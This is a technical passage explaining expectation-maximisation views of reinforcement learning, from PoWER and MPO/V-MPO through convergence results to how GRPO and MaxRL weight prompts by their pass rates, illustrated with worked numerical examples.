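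Their algorithm, PoWER (Policy learning by Weighting Exploration with the Returns), applies such weights to random perturbations of the policy's parameters. If one attempt raises a parameter by 0.1 and earns 3, while another lowers it by 0.1 and earns 1, the parameter goes up by the weighted average of the two changes, 0.05. This update needs no learning rate. PoWER also reuses earlier attempts so that the robot has to make fewer new ones. It corrects for the older policy that produced them and discards those that this correction makes almost irrelevant.

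Kober and Peters compared PoWER with several policy-gradient methods and with a version of reward-weighted regression extended to whole episodes. On two simulated reaching tasks, PoWER's solutions were as good as those of the best policy-gradient methods, or slightly better, and it found them noticeably faster. The extended reward-weighted regression did worse than every other method. PoWER and reward-weighted regression are both EM methods that weight actions by the rewards that follow, so the weighting cannot explain the gap between them, but they explore differently. Reward-weighted regression adds independent noise to every motor command, and over a long movement its effects partly cancel out. PoWER's perturbations depend on the robot's state. Starting from a human demonstration, a real robot arm used PoWER to learn to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Kober and Peters judged methods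 with independent noise too fragile for this task.

Kober and Peters dropped the earlier rewards, arguing that they contribute zero on average. This is exactly true for the gradient at the current policy, but it may not hold for the large steps that EM takes. A different choice of hidden variable gives a better justification for dropping them. In 2006 Marc Toussaint and Amos Storkey treated the time when the reward arrives as hidden, alongside the states and actions. Their method scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, picks a stopping time at random and counts the attempt as a success with probability equal to the reward at that time. Vlassis, Toussaint and colleagues (2009), in *Learning Model-free Robot Control by a Monte Carlo EM Algorithm*, trace the idea of treating rewards as probabilities of imaginary events back to Cooper in 1988.

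The random stopping time also accounts for *discounting*, the convention of multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, for some γ below 1. If the stopping time equals t with probability (1 − γ)γ^t, the probability of success is (1 − γ) times the expected discounted reward. Maximising one therefore maximises the other, without exponentiating the reward. An action taken after the stopping time cannot affect success, so it receives no credit for an earlier reward.

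Toussaint and Storkey assumed a known model of the environment. When only samples are available, their construction wastes data because it uses only the last reward of each attempt. Vlassis and Toussaint (2009), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning as Mixture Learning*, confirmed in trials that this construction would need unrealistically many attempts. They split the discounting between two random times, one for the length of the attempt and one for the step within it whose reward decides success. Every reward in the attempt then contributes to the weights, and the probability of success remains proportional to the discounted reward. On a small chain of states, their algorithm found the best policy in all five runs with 50 attempts per round, but often settled on a worse one with 10.

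PoWER is the special case in which every attempt has the same length and rewards are not discounted. Vlassis and colleagues found that there was always some fixed length with which PoWER could improve the policy, even on tasks without a natural end, but that the right length depended on the task and the starting point. Using random lengths removed the need to choose one. It also led to better policies in a simulated problem with a rare reward, although Vlassis and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary.

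All these methods evaluate an action by what happened after it in a single attempt. MPO instead trains a second network to predict the average return that follows each action in each state, and weights individual actions by exp(value/T). For every state in its store of past experience, MPO can sample several actions from the current policy and compare their predicted values without moving the robot again. According to Abdolmaleki and colleagues, relative entropy policy search cannot do this because it optimises the joint distribution of states and actions, while MPO optimises only the distribution of actions in each state.

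Using predicted values has two drawbacks. They assume that the old policy will choose all later actions, so the E-step optimises only one action at a time and remains incomplete. Errors in the predictions also affect the weights exponentially, so if the network overrates an action by an amount equal to the temperature, the action's weight is 2.7 times too large. On balance, the benefits outweighed these drawbacks in MPO's experiments. MPO needed fewer than 1,000 trajectories per task on average, while proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method that learns only from fresh samples, sometimes took ten times as long. But the other methods with learned action values also clearly beat proximal policy optimisation on this measure, so EM explains only part of MPO's advantage.

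### Luck that looks like success

Conditioning on success can favour a worse action when the reward depends partly on chance. Suppose the policy chooses with equal probability between a safe action, which always earns 0.5, and a gamble, which earns 0 or 0.9 with equal chances. The gamble is worse, with an average reward of 0.45. At a temperature of 0.2, the safe action has a weight of exp(2.5), about 12.2. The gamble's weight is either exp(0) = 1 or exp(4.5), about 90.0, which averages 45.5. The E-step therefore raises the gamble's probability from 0.5 to 0.79 in the target distribution.

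The exponential causes this, because it enlarges differences among high rewards much more than among low ones. At this temperature, the gamble gets the same weight as a certain reward of 0.76. The safe action gets more weight than the gamble only above a temperature of about 2. The methods of Toussaint, Storkey and Vlassis avoid this problem because they use rewards directly as success probabilities, which makes the gamble's weight its average reward, 0.45. A lucky attempt can still distort their estimate in a small batch.

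Levine identifies the mistake in the inference itself. Given that the attempt succeeded, it probably was a lucky one: among successful gambles, the outcome of 0.9 has a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.5. Exact conditioning changes the odds in the environment along with the policy, as if the learner could influence both. In a long task the error builds up step by step. Let V(s) be the logarithm of the probability that everything from state s onwards succeeds, with rewards measured in units of the temperature. For an action a that leads to a random next state s′, exact inference gives

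Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)],

where E is the average over the possible next states and Q is the corresponding quantity for a state and an action together. One excellent outcome can dominate this average even if the others are terrible.

Levine's remedy is to forbid the inference to alter the environment. Among all the distributions over trajectories that keep the real transition probabilities, it selects the one with the smallest KL divergence to the distribution conditioned on success. Only the policy can vary, and the recursion becomes

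Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)].

The average now comes before the exponential. The gamble's weight is exp(0.45/0.2), about 9.5, and the safe action's is 12.2, so the target gives the safe action a probability of 0.56. MPO's E-step imposes the same restriction. Its weights use predicted average returns, so it also avoids giving actions extra weight for lucky outcomes, as long as those predictions are accurate.

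The restricted distribution is no longer the true distribution given success, so the lower bound in the EM proof no longer equals the log-likelihood. Levine concedes that the step departs from the convenient framework he started with. This matters less than it might seem, because maximising the likelihood is what favoured the gamble. The restricted version instead maximises Sabes and Jordan's objective, which is expected reward plus the temperature times the policy's entropy. With a reference policy, the objective becomes expected reward minus the temperature times a KL divergence.

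When nothing random happens after the policy's choices, the two recursions agree and the objection no longer applies. This is the case when a language model writes an answer for a program to check, because adding a given token to the text always produces the same new text. If the reward is noisy, as it is when raters disagree, exponentiating single scores brings the problem back.

### Uncertainty about the environment

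Levine's correction applies to an environment whose probabilities are known. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) objected in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that a learner usually doesn't know these probabilities, and that the framework doesn't account for this uncertainty. A learner ought to try some actions to gain information, even if they look poor on present evidence.

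Their simplest example has many actions, only one of which has an unknown reward. Action 1 always earns 1. Action 2 always earns 2 or always earns −2, and the learner considers both equally likely. All the other actions earn slightly less than 1. If the task will continue for long, the learner should try action 2 once, even though it may earn 3 less than action 1, and then stay with whichever action is better. Before that trial, however, the expected reward of action 2 is 0. With ten actions, equal prior probabilities for the actions and a temperature of 0.2, the exponential target gives action 2 a probability of about 1 in 1,330.

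O'Donoghue and colleagues measured the *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action. The ideal strategy loses 1.5 on average. Thompson sampling, which samples an environment from the learner's current beliefs and acts as if it were the true one, loses 2. For soft Q-learning, an algorithm that follows from the inference framework, the loss grows with the number of actions even at the best temperature. Soft Q-learning showed the same weakness in a grid task where the agent reaches the reward only by moving right at every step. The number of episodes it needed grew exponentially with the size of the grid, both with exact tables and with small neural networks.

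The proposed correction, K-learning, computes the exponential weight for each environment that the learner considers possible and then averages these weights. For action 2, it averages exp(10) and exp(−10), which raises the chance of selecting that action to 89%. Levine removed this same optimistic averaging, but K-learning applies it to what the learner doesn't know instead of to what is truly random. The learner can find out which environment it is in by trying action 2 once, but it can't predict the next toss of a coin from earlier ones.

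The criticism is sound, but it also applies to most alternatives to EM. Ordinary policy-gradient methods also explore by varying their actions at random, regardless of what the learner has yet to find out. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that algorithms from the inference framework can do extremely well when exploration is not the main difficulty, and leave open whether K-learning would work in large problems.

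## The M-step: fitting the policy to the target

The E-step produces a target distribution q, which gives each output its probability among successful attempts. The M-step then changes the policy's parameters θ to maximise

L(θ) = Σ q(y|x) log π(y|x; θ), summed over outputs y.

This is supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce given examples, except that the examples are weighted. An output with weight 0.4 counts as much as two outputs with weight 0.2 each. As with any maximum-likelihood fit, maximising L minimises KL(q ‖ π).

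### Tables, bell curves and networks

If the policy is a table with a separate entry for each output, the best fit is the target itself.

For a robot whose action is a number, the policy is often a Gaussian (a bell curve) with an adjustable mean and variance. The best fit again has a formula. With sampled actions aᵢ and weights wᵢ,

μ′ = Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ and σ′² = Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − μ′)² / Σ wᵢ.

Suppose a policy with mean 0 and variance 0.67 tries the forces −1, 0 and 1, which succeed with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Fitting the policy to these forces, weighted by their success probabilities, gives a new mean of 0.44 and a new variance of 0.50. The policy has moved in the right direction, but it has also narrowed. The best force may still lie far beyond 1.

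The M-step has no closed-form solution for a neural network, so the program increases L by gradient ascent. It can draw outputs from the reference policy and multiply the gradient of each one's log-probability by its weight, or it can keep each output with probability equal to its success probability and weight the kept outputs equally. Outputs with zero weight contribute nothing to the gradient, so their probability falls only because the probability of other outputs rises. Lowering the probability of rejected outputs directly requires an extra KL term.

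### Why the first step is a policy-gradient step

Consider the gradient of L before the policy has moved, when π still equals π_ref. Substituting the formula for the target gives

∇L = Σ q(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = (1 / p(S|x)) Σ π_ref(y|x) p(S|y,x) ∇log π(y|x).

The sum on the right is the policy gradient, with the success probability as the reward, and p(S|x) is the expected reward J. So the first gradient step of the M-step follows ∇J / J. In the running example, the gradient of L is −0.267 for A's score, +0.049 for B's and +0.219 for C's. These are the policy-gradient values, −0.115, +0.021 and +0.094, divided by J = 0.43.

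This follows from the lower bound in the EM proof. After an exact E-step, the bound equals the log-likelihood at the current parameters and lies on or below it everywhere else. Since both are smooth, they have the same gradient at that point. A program that takes one gradient step per batch and then draws new samples is therefore running REINFORCE with a rescaled learning rate. With many prompts, the divisor J varies between them, so the rescaling also changes how much each prompt counts.

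The result applies to whatever quantity the E-step used as a weight. With the weights exp(r/T), the first step follows the gradient of the average of exp(r/T), which can point in a different direction from the gradient of expected reward. At a temperature of 0.2, this step lowers B's score, whereas the gradient of expected reward raises it. *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up to MPO, notes that using action values directly as weights, without the exponential, would bring the algorithm close to a policy-gradient method.

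The two methods differ from the second gradient step onwards. The M-step keeps moving the policy towards the same target and stops when the policy matches it. In the running example, the M-step's gradient is then zero, but a policy gradient computed from new samples would be −0.092 for A, −0.034 for B and +0.127 for C. The sign for B has changed because B's success probability of 0.5 is above the old average of 0.43 but below the new one of 0.60. EM accounts for the change in the average only at the next E-step.

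A policy-gradient method can also take several steps on old samples if it multiplies each reward by the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). This gives an estimate of the new policy's expected reward, which is highest when the policy puts all its probability on the best output in the batch, even if the batch is small. Policy-gradient methods that reuse samples therefore limit how far each update can move the policy. The M-step uses the logarithm of π instead of the ratio. The logarithm falls without limit as an output's probability approaches zero, so the best fit gives some probability to every output that has positive weight.

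### Large steps and stale data

Since the target stays fixed during the M-step, the program can take hundreds of gradient steps on one batch without collecting new outputs or rewards. This matters when each attempt occupies a robot or takes a large model a long time to generate. The fitting can also run separately from the sampling, using ordinary supervised training software.

Reusing an old batch can lower the expected reward. Suppose two exact rounds of EM on A, B and C raise the expected reward to 0.73. Fitting the policy again to the first batch with its original weights lowers it back to 0.60. EM's guarantee does not cover this update, because the samples come from an earlier policy than the one the update starts from.

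The remedy is to multiply each weight by the ratio of the output's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. The ratios are 0.16 for A, 0.97 for B and 3.15 for C, and applying them to the old batch gives the correct expected reward for the third round, 0.80. However, an output that was once very rare can have a ratio in the hundreds, and a few such samples then dominate the fit. *V-MPO* (Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that caps the ratio at 1. In the example, this cap would make the update lower the expected reward from 0.73 to 0.70, so capping is safer for data that is only slightly out of date.

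### When the policy cannot match the target

A cart has to steer round a post. A steering angle of 0 is straight ahead, and the cart always succeeds if the angle is between 0.6 and 1.4 to either side. At any other angle it succeeds 1% of the time. The reference policy is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which succeeds 39.31% of the time. The target has two peaks, one on each side of the post.

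A single Gaussian cannot have two peaks. Its best-fitting mean is the weighted average of the angles, which is 0 because left and right cancel out, and its best-fitting standard deviation is 0.975. The fitted policy succeeds 39.34% of the time. The success rate has not fallen, as EM guarantees, but the most probable angle still points straight at the post. This fit is very different from a narrow policy that always goes to one side.

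| Policy | KL(target ‖ policy) | KL(policy ‖ target) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.975 | 0.86 | 1.89 | 0.39 |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 0.2 | 23.2 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The M-step uses the target-first divergence, which heavily penalises the narrow policy for almost never steering the other way. The policy-first divergence prefers the narrow policy, but a policy-gradient method that started from the broad Gaussian would probably not find it, because by symmetry the gradient for the mean is zero there.

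Spreading out is an advantage when the policy is flexible enough to give both sides high probability and the gap between them low probability. A mixture of two Gaussians or a table of separate steering angles could do this here. If one way to succeed later stops working, the policy still has the other.

Reversing the divergence would also change the method. Song and colleagues show that, for an exponential target, minimising KL(π ‖ q) is equivalent to maximising expected advantage minus a KL penalty for leaving the old policy. An action's *advantage* is its expected return minus the average return from that state. This is the same problem the E-step solved, restricted to policies the network can represent. They therefore regard supervised policy update, an earlier method that minimises this divergence, as closer to policy-gradient algorithms.

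### MPO's limit on the M-step

MPO, whose E-step weights actions by exp(value/T), shows how these ideas worked in a full algorithm. It repeats the following loop.

1. The robot acts, and the program adds its experience to a store.
2. The program draws states from the store, samples several actions for each from the reference policy, and uses a value network to predict their returns.
3. It computes the weights and takes a gradient step that fits the policy to the weighted actions.
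4. After 1,000 rounds of steps 2 and 3, the fitted policy becomes the new reference policy.

The value network trains alongside the policy, on the stored experience. Because the stored actions came from older policies, its training targets include a correction with ratios capped at 1. The M-step avoids most of this problem because it samples new actions from the reference policy, so only the states and the experience used to train the value network are old.

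The method's name comes from an addition to the M-step. *Maximum a posteriori* estimation maximises the log-likelihood plus the logarithm of a prior, a distribution over parameters chosen in advance. Abdolmaleki and colleagues centre the prior on the current parameters and approximate it by a penalty on KL(π_ref ‖ π), which they then turn into a fixed limit. The E-step's own limit restricts only the weights on sampled actions, so a network trained on those actions can still change its behaviour in states and at actions outside the batch.

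Gaussian policies have separate limits for the two parts of the KL divergence: 0.1 for the mean and 0.0001 for the covariance, which extends variance to several action dimensions. The mean can then move quickly while the policy keeps exploring. A follow-up paper found that even with a KL limit, weighted maximum likelihood kept shrinking the variance on a simple test function, and the policy stopped before it reached the optimum.

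It solved this by fitting the mean with the old covariance, and the covariance about the old mean. In the example with three forces, the variance about the old mean is 0.69, so the policy widens slightly instead of shrinking to a variance of 0.50. On the test function, the policy widened until it found the optimum and then narrowed. For a single Gaussian, the combined update still never lowers L, so EM's guarantee holds. When Abdolmaleki and colleagues removed the KL limits, a simulated humanoid learning to stand became unstable and ended with considerably lower performance.

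MPO has a proof of improvement, but it assumes that the M-step takes a single, sufficiently small gradient step and omits the prior. The proof doesn't cover the many steps that the algorithm takes between changes of the reference policy, so only experiments support taking those steps.

The main results of 2018 were on simulated bodies. On an obstacle course for a two-legged walker, MPO needed about 70,000 trajectories to find a solution at least as good as what proximal policy optimisation found in about a million. Abdolmaleki and colleagues also tested MPO on five Atari games with the same KL settings. It matched the best of the older methods on Pong and came close on Tennis, but it scored 360.5 on Breakout, where the best older method scored 748, and it had the lowest score of the learning algorithms on Q*bert.

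In one comparison, they isolated the effect of the M-step by replacing the weighted samples with a second parametric policy, trained by gradient within a KL limit. This made a separate M-step unnecessary and the algorithm similar to proximal policy optimisation. The final performance was only slightly worse, but learning was slower, which they attributed to the stricter KL limit this version needed. On those three tasks, the main benefit of fitting to a target was therefore that the policy needed less data to learn.

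### V-MPO and fresh data

V-MPO does not use a store of old experience. It learns only the average return from each state, and estimates an action's advantage by subtracting that average from the return that followed the action. The E-step discards the half of each batch with the lowest advantages and weights the rest by exp(advantage/T). Song and colleagues found that discarding these samples improved learning substantially. It is equivalent to giving below-median actions a success probability of zero.

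V-MPO's M-step maximises the weighted log-likelihood within a KL limit, as MPO's does. The reference policy, which generates the data, stays fixed for 10 to 1,000 learning steps, depending on the task. Because V-MPO exponentiates returns from single attempts instead of predicted averages, it's more likely than MPO to reward lucky actions.

Song and colleagues used V-MPO to train one agent on 57 Atari games at once, and repeated the training with 24 different settings. Every run scored higher overall than the best run of IMPALA, a policy-gradient method whose settings had been tuned during training. V-MPO's image-processing network had four times as many channels per layer, so the comparison is not purely between algorithms. On Demon Attack, V-MPO scored only about 20,000 against IMPALA's 78,000, and both scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare.

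In continuous control, V-MPO reached higher final returns than MPO on a running humanoid with 22 joint movements, but MPO needed far less data. V-MPO also learned to make a humanoid with 56 joint movements run and jump over gaps using camera images, but it learned this task poorly without the M-step's KL limit. Together with the standing humanoid result, this is good evidence that large networks need a limit on the M-step, which the original EM procedure doesn't have.

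### What repeated rounds converge to

If the policy can match every target exactly, each round multiplies an output's probability by its success probability and rescales. After k rounds,

π_k(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) p(S|y,x)^k,

where π₀ is the starting policy. The running example shows how quickly the probabilities concentrate.

| Rounds | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.430 |
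| 1 | 0.233 | 0.349 | 0.419 | 0.598 |
| 2 | 0.078 | 0.292 | 0.630 | 0.729 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.200 | 0.778 | 0.805 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.073 | 0.925 | 0.870 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 0.898 |

Each round multiplies the odds of C over B by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Progress is slow when success probabilities are close. Two initially equally likely responses with success probabilities of 0.90 and 0.89 need about 412 rounds before the better one is 100 times as probable. Responses with equal success probabilities keep their starting odds. If every label is 0 or 1, raising it to the power k changes nothing, so a single exact round restricts the policy to correct answers and later rounds have no effect.

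The formula also shows that the policy can lose variety over repeated rounds, even though each M-step fit covers the whole target. The target narrows from round to round unless the good outputs are equally good. As with exponential weights, extra rounds act like a lower temperature, so stopping early keeps the policy closer to where it started.

In a task with several actions, the value of an action depends on what the policy does afterwards, so it changes between rounds. The power of k becomes a product of k different values, and convergence to the best policy is no longer obvious. Štrupl and colleagues proved it for reward-weighted regression under these assumptions:

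- The sets of states and actions are closed and bounded, and rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously across them.
- All rewards are positive, and the weights are the expected discounted returns themselves.
- The starting policy gives every action positive probability and varies continuously across actions.
- Every round uses exact values, and the policy can take any form in each state.

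Under these conditions, the policy's probability concentrates on the best actions in every state and its value converges to the best possible. The proof first shows that values rise in every round and, because they cannot exceed a fixed maximum, approach a limit. Eventually, each round shrinks the probability of any clearly inferior action, relative to the best ones, by at least a constant factor. All the probability therefore ends up on actions that are best according to the limiting values, and Štrupl and colleagues show that only an optimal policy's values are consistent with this.

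The speed of convergence depends on the set of actions. With two actions that earn 2 and 1, starting from equal probabilities, the expected reward is within 0.001 of the optimum after ten rounds. If the action is instead any number x between 0 and 1 and earns 1 + x, a policy that starts out uniform is 0.17 short of the optimum after ten rounds and 0.02 short after a hundred. This case is slower because there are always actions almost as good as the best one, and separating them takes many rounds.

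The last assumption fails for neural networks. States share parameters, so improving the fit in one can worsen it in another. Štrupl and colleagues note that the resulting compromise between states would give more weight to those that the policy visits often and that already have high values. The values also come from samples or another network, and training stops before the fit is exact. Štrupl and colleagues expect convergence to a local optimum at best once networks approximate the policy or its values. Local optima can arise even with exact values, as they did for the 1997 rule with two independent choices.

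Other assumptions can hold without helping much in practice. A network that converts scores into probabilities gives every output some chance, but an output with a one-in-a-billion chance will almost certainly never appear in a batch. Adding a large enough constant to bounded rewards makes them positive, as the theorem requires, but MPO and V-MPO use exponential weights instead, so the theorem doesn't cover them even when the policy is unrestricted.

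## How the objective can differ from expected reward

For a single prompt whose rewards are success probabilities, the same policy maximises both EM's objective and expected reward. Training sets contain many prompts, so the logarithm in EM's objective can go in two places. The *pass rate* p(x) is the probability that one sampled answer to prompt x is correct. One objective, log E[p(x)], is the logarithm of the average pass rate over prompts. The other, E[log p(x)], is the average of the logarithm of each prompt's pass rate. Accounts of EM for policies often call either one the log-likelihood, but the two can rank policies in opposite orders.

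Suppose there are two prompts and two methods of answering them.

| | Pass rate, prompt 1 | Pass rate, prompt 2 | Average | Log of the average | Average of the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −1.20 |
| Method 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.80 | −0.80 |

Method 1 has the higher expected reward, and therefore the higher log of the average pass rate, but Method 2 has the higher average of the log. That average increases with the product of the two pass rates, which is the chance of getting both prompts right with one attempt at each. This chance is 0.09 for Method 1 and 0.20 for Method 2.

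### Two versions of EM

The objective that EM maximises depends on how the E-step normalises its weights. Suppose the policy cannot distinguish the two prompts, and its only parameter is a, the probability of using Method 1. At a = 0.5, the pass rates on the two prompts are 0.675 and 0.275, and the expected reward is 0.475.

One version of the E-step pools the prompts, so each method's weight is its share of the total reward from both prompts. Method 1 contributes 0.50 of the total 0.95, so the M-step sets a to 0.526, and the expected reward rises to 0.476. Further rounds move a towards 1, which maximises expected reward. This is the version that matches Dayan and Hinton's proof, if we count the randomly drawn prompt as part of the hidden variable.

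The other version applies Bayes' rule to each prompt separately. Method 1 accounts for 0.667 of the successes on prompt 1 and 0.182 of those on prompt 2. The M-step sets a to the average of these shares, 0.424, and the expected reward falls to 0.471. Further rounds take a to 1/7, where the expected reward is 0.457. The average log probability of success rises in every round, from −0.842 at the start to −0.791 at the end. EM guarantees that this objective won't fall, but it doesn't guarantee the same for expected reward. The E-step's target distribution q(y|x) belongs to this second version, because it divides by p(S|x) for each prompt.

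The way a program weights correct answers can change how much each prompt counts in training. Suppose it samples 100 answers to each of two prompts, and 90 are correct for the easy prompt and 10 for the hard one. If it fits the policy to all 100 correct answers equally, the easy prompt makes up 90% of the training data. If it gives each prompt the same total weight, each correct answer to the hard prompt counts nine times as much as one to the easy prompt.

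The gradients show the same difference:

∇ log E[p(x)] = E[∇p(x)] / E[p(x)], and ∇ E[log p(x)] = E[∇p(x) / p(x)].

The first is the gradient of expected reward divided by a single number, so it points in the same direction. The second divides each prompt's gradient by that prompt's pass rate, so a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 gets a weight of about 1.1, and one with a pass rate of 0.1 gets a weight of 10.

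A policy flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly every time would maximise both objectives. They conflict when improving the policy on one prompt makes it worse on another. The two objectives can also lead a network to learn the prompts in different orders, and training may stop long before it reaches any optimum.

### A function of the pass rate for each algorithm

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, placed several common algorithms for language models in one family. Each algorithm samples several answers to a prompt, labels them right or wrong, and moves the policy along a weighted sum of the gradients of their log-probabilities. Davis and Recht proved that, for a broad class of weights, this is gradient ascent on the average of h(p(x)) over prompts x, where p(x) is the pass rate on x and the weights determine the function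 h. By the chain rule, the gradient for each prompt is h′(p) ∇p, so h′(p) determines how much a prompt with pass rate p counts.

For plain REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0, h(p) = p, and every prompt has a weight of 1.

For rejection sampling, in which the policy learns only from its correct answers, h is the logarithm or close to it. If the program keeps sampling until it has a fixed number of correct answers to each prompt, its average gradient is exactly the gradient of log p. If it instead draws a fixed number of samples, averages over the correct ones and skips the prompt when there are none, h approaches the logarithm as the number of samples grows.

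GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) subtracts the average reward of a prompt's samples from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. If rewards are 0 or 1 and a sample earns 1 with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the weight on the gradient of p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). With many samples, the objective h(p) approaches 2 arcsin √p. Dividing by the variance instead would make h(p) the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

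Designers of such algorithms usually present these weights as a way to reduce noise. Williams showed that subtracting a suitable baseline does only that, but dividing by a quantity that varies from prompt to prompt also changes the objective. Conversely, Davis and Recht show how to choose weights so that training approximately maximises almost any smooth h. Each answer's weight depends on whether it is right and on how many of the other samples are right.

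They saw no reason to prefer any h over the identity function, which gives expected reward. In their view, the logarithm has a natural interpretation as maximum likelihood only if a prompt has exactly one correct answer. A classifier learns from a recorded label, but a proof or a program can be correct in many ways. One can still call log p(x) the log-likelihood of S, the event that the policy succeeds on prompt x. However, the trainer assumes success on every prompt because that is the goal, not because anyone observed it. The usual statistical arguments for maximum likelihood concern estimation from real data, so they don't settle which objective to use.

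### How MaxRL approaches the logarithm

Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue for the logarithm and give a practical way to approach it, which they call MaxRL. They start from the series

log p = −[ (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + … ].

The term (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k independent samples all fail, or 1 minus *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of the k is correct. The gradient of the log is therefore

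∇ log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Expected reward keeps only the first term. The later terms matter most for prompts that the policy rarely gets right, where a second or a tenth attempt adds a lot to the chance of success. In the earlier example, Method 1 has the better average pass@1 (0.50 against 0.45), but Method 2 is already ahead at pass@2 (0.70 against 0.59).

Stopping the series after T terms gives an objective of order T, with the weight

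1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)ᵀ⁻¹ = (1 − (1 − p)ᵀ) / p.

| Objective | Weight at pass rate 0.01 | at 0.5 | at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 10.1 | 2 | 10.1 |
| MaxRL, order 16 | 14.9 | 2 | 1.01 |
| MaxRL, order 128 | 72.4 | 2 | 1.01 |
| Full likelihood | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |

Only the ratios within a row matter, because the learning rate multiplies the whole row. For hard prompts, GRPO's weights lie between those of expected reward and those of the likelihood, but GRPO also gives a large weight to prompts that the policy almost always gets right. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that this contributes to the drop in pass@k that often follows GRPO training, though they did not test this.

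To estimate the order-N gradient, the program draws N answers to a prompt and adds up the gradients of the log-probabilities of the K correct ones, as REINFORCE does. It then divides the sum by K instead of N, or sets the estimate to zero if K is zero. The correct answers are samples from the distribution of successful answers, so when there is at least one, their average gradient is an unbiased estimate of ∇log p, which equals ∇p/p. The probability of getting at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The expected estimate is the product of these two quantities, which gives ∇p the order-N weight from the table. This procedure is also rejection sampling with a fixed number of samples, for which Davis and Recht had already derived the same objective, up to a constant.

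Drawing more samples therefore changes the objective in MaxRL, whereas in REINFORCE it only makes the estimate less noisy. Going from 16 samples to 128 in MaxRL reduces the noise too, but it also raises the order, so the weight of a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 goes from 14.9 to 72.4. With 16 samples, such a prompt produces no correct answer 85% of the time, and no method of averaging can make up for the missing correct answers.

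The version that Tajwar and colleagues use in practice also subtracts the average reward, so each answer's weight is (r − r̄)/r̄, where r̄ is the average for that prompt. If one answer in 16 is correct, it gets a weight of 15 and each wrong answer gets −1, whereas GRPO would give weights of 3.9 and −0.26. If eight are correct, both methods give 1 and −1. Because the program skips prompts without any correct answer, the subtraction lowers the order from N to N − 1.

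In per-prompt EM, the first gradient step of each M-step follows ∇p/p. MaxRL approximates that step, then draws new samples instead of continuing to fit the old ones, so it uses the procedure of a policy gradient to maximise the objective of per-prompt EM. Pooled EM uses EM's procedure of fitting a fixed target, but it maximises expected reward, as a policy gradient does. A practitioner can therefore choose the procedure and the objective separately.

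### What happened in the experiments

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where the exact likelihood is available for comparison. They trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet to sample class labels, with a reward of 1 for the right label. With 1,024 or more samples per image, MaxRL came close to supervised training on the labels. GRPO improved with more samples but stayed behind, and REINFORCE barely learned.

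REINFORCE's failure is weaker evidence about the objective than it seems. An untrained network gives the right one of 1,000 classes a probability of about 0.001 for nearly every image, so weighting by 1/p makes every step about 1,000 times larger and favours almost no image over another. But the highest learning rate that Tajwar and colleagues tried was only ten times the one they used. They acknowledge that REINFORCE may have failed because the network started from scratch. The comparison still shows that the estimator approaches the likelihood as the theory predicts.

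The next test trained a 3-million-parameter transformer to write out paths through mazes. The training set had a million different mazes, so the model could not benefit from memorising them. After 9,000 training steps, MaxRL with 4 samples per maze beat RLOO with 128 at every pass@k. RLOO is a policy-gradient method whose baseline for each sample is the average reward of the other samples. MaxRL with 16 samples also beat GRPO with 128.

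A third experiment tested the effect of scarce data by training a language model with 360 million parameters for 50 passes over GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. The following table gives the results in per cent for this task and for a longer maze run with smaller batches, both with 128 samples per prompt. The PKPO method trains directly for pass@k at a chosen k, here 16.

| Method | Maze, pass@1 | Maze, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
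|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
| PKPO | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

MaxRL leads even at pass@1, which is expected reward. It also beat PKPO in the maze at pass@16, the measure PKPO trains for, by 92.2 to 76.7. A policy that maximised expected reward on the training mazes would have at least as high a pass@1 there as any other policy, and with a million mazes the results on new ones should be similar. So the gap in the maze must come mainly from how training proceeded. A method that gives little weight to hard prompts may stop finding correct answers to them, and then it can no longer learn from them. Consistent with this, MaxRL kept producing at least one correct answer for a larger fraction of the training prompts.

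On GSM8K, the ranking of the methods depended on when training stopped. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes over the data, when MaxRL was still behind. MaxRL overtook them after about 30 passes. By the end of training, most training prompts had a pass rate of 0 or 1 under GRPO and RLOO, while many were still in between under MaxRL.

The largest experiment trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics prompts for 1,000 steps, with 16 samples per prompt. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at pass@1 on the four main test sets. For large k, it improved pass@k over both GRPO and the original model in seven of eight combinations of model and test set. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO for the same result.

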